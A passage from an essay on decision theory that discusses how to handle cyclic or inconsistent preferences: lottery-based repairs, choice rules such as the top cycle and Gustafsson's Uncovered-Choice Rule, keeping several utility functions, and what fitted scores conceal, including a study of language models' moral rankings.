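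Lotteries are less useful if the agent has a stable cycle among whole outcomes. Suppose she ranks D above A, B and C, and E below them. She is indifferent between A and a 62% chance of D with E otherwise, and between C and a 58% chance of D with E otherwise. Her answers about lotteries therefore imply that she prefers A to C. If she still prefers C to A when she compares them directly, her preferences form a longer cycle. She prefers C to A, is indifferent between A and the 62% chance, prefers the 62% chance to the 58% chance, and is indifferent between the 58% chance and C.

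Preferences about lotteries can also be inconsistent in new ways. niplav imagines an agent choosing between lotteries that each yield either A or B. The agent prefers a 75% chance of A to a 25% chance, but prefers a 30% chance of A to a 70% chance. The first preference implies that A is better than B, and the second implies that A is worse. niplav looked for a general way to repair inconsistent preferences about lotteries but did not find one. Even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, so one cannot list all the comparisons and search for the closest ranking.

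### Choosing without a utility function

An agent who refuses to give up any of her judgements can still follow a rule for choosing. The simplest, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Maximization Rule, permits an option only if she doesn't prefer any other available option to it. If all the available options form a cycle, the rule permits none of them, because she prefers some other option to each one.

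A weaker rule lets her choose any option in the "top cycle", the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it. If she prefers A, B and C to a fourth option D, the top cycle is A, B and C, so she can at least reject D.

But the top cycle can include clearly wasteful options. Let A− again be A minus a small fee, and suppose the agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−. All four options belong to the top cycle, because A− beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The rule would therefore let her choose A−, which means paying for A when she could have it for free.

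Gustafsson's Uncovered-Choice Rule avoids this. It forbids an option X if the agent prefers some other option Y to X and to everything she prefers X to. Here, she prefers A to A−, and she also prefers A to B, the only option she prefers A− to. The rule therefore forbids A− but permits A, B and C. When there are no ties, the permitted options are exactly those that beat every other option, either directly or by beating something that beats it. Shen and colleagues call these options "kings".

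This rule doesn't protect her if she faces a series of offers and makes a new plan each time. Gustafsson describes an agent who starts with A and plans to trade it for C and then C for B, which the rule permits. Once she has B, she can only keep it or trade it for A−, and the rule now permits that trade because A is no longer available.

The rule also does little to answer Handfield's objection that cyclic betterness would make it rational to choose torture. Suppose that in Rachels's chain of 26 pains, each pain is better than all the later ones, except that Z is better than A. The top cycle contains all 26. The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits only the two most intense pains, A and B, and the mildest, Z, so it still permits choosing a year of agony.

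### Keeping several utility functions

We can keep several rankings instead of forcing all the comparisons into one. A commenter on Aird's post says that when depressed, they care only about becoming happy again, but in a better mood they care about truth and other people's well-being. A separate utility function for each mood would describe this person better than an average of the two, and would also let us predict when their choices will change.

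Two rankings are enough to keep every preference in a simple cycle. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking A, B, C keeps the first two preferences and C, A, B keeps the third. Many more rankings can be needed if each consistent combination of preferences must also appear together in at least one ranking. In a stack of separate cycles, for example, one preference from each cycle forms a consistent combination. niplav shows that keeping every consistent combination takes at least 1.5^n rankings for n cycles, which is more than 600 million for 50 cycles.

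When the functions rank outcomes differently, the agent can use the one that fits her present situation, but then she may later undo what she does now. If she adds the functions up with weights, she has a single utility function again. If she compares each pair of outcomes by majority vote among the functions, she can get a cycle again.

### What a fitted function hides

People with very different preferences can have the same scores. Someone who prefers A to B by 1 and A to C by 1, and is indifferent between B and C, gets scores of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The agent whose preferences were 86% cyclic gets the same scores. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the first agent is perfectly consistent and the second would reject two of the three comparisons the scores imply.

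Chawla and colleagues make a similar objection to summarising language models with one ranking. They estimated several separate rankings for each model on the car dilemmas. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of Qwen's separate rankings conflicted with some of GPT-OSS's. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differed overall but had some similar separate rankings. In the human data, an average would hide the ranking that protected doctors and executives, which had a weight of 26%. An average can also mislead someone who uses a language model, because each user gets a single answer, which may follow one of the less common rankings.

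Reporting the leftover inconsistency along with the scores partly answers this objection. Readers then know not to rely too much on the scores, but not whether the inconsistency comes from mistakes, changing moods or a stable cycle. To find out, someone has to go back and ask the person.

Counting the cycles that include each comparison can show which one to ask about again first. In Regenwetter and colleagues' example, a person's comparisons of 102 items all fit a single ranking, except that she prefers the bottom item to the top one. All 100 cycles include that comparison, and every other comparison appears in at most one. If she made a mistake, she can correct it without changing the rest of her ranking.

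A single cycle of three gives no such clue, because each comparison appears in it once. Least squares doesn't help either, since it changes all three strengths by the same amount. The agent has to look at her reasons. The professor, for example, could ask himself why rank matters when he would lose $500 but not when he would lose $1,000. He might decide that he had overlooked the value of rank in the larger comparison, and stop ranking C above A. Or he might decide that $500 is less trivial than he had assumed, and give up the other two judgements.

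Reflection can also depend on the order of the questions. If a researcher asks the professor whether he wants to change one particular judgement, the professor may give it up simply because it is the one in front of him. It is better to show him all three judgements together, tell him that they form a cycle, and let him say that he has no preference or that he stands by all of them. If he stands by all three, a researcher can still fit a utility function to his answers, but it will rank at least one pair of contracts in a way he has considered and rejected.
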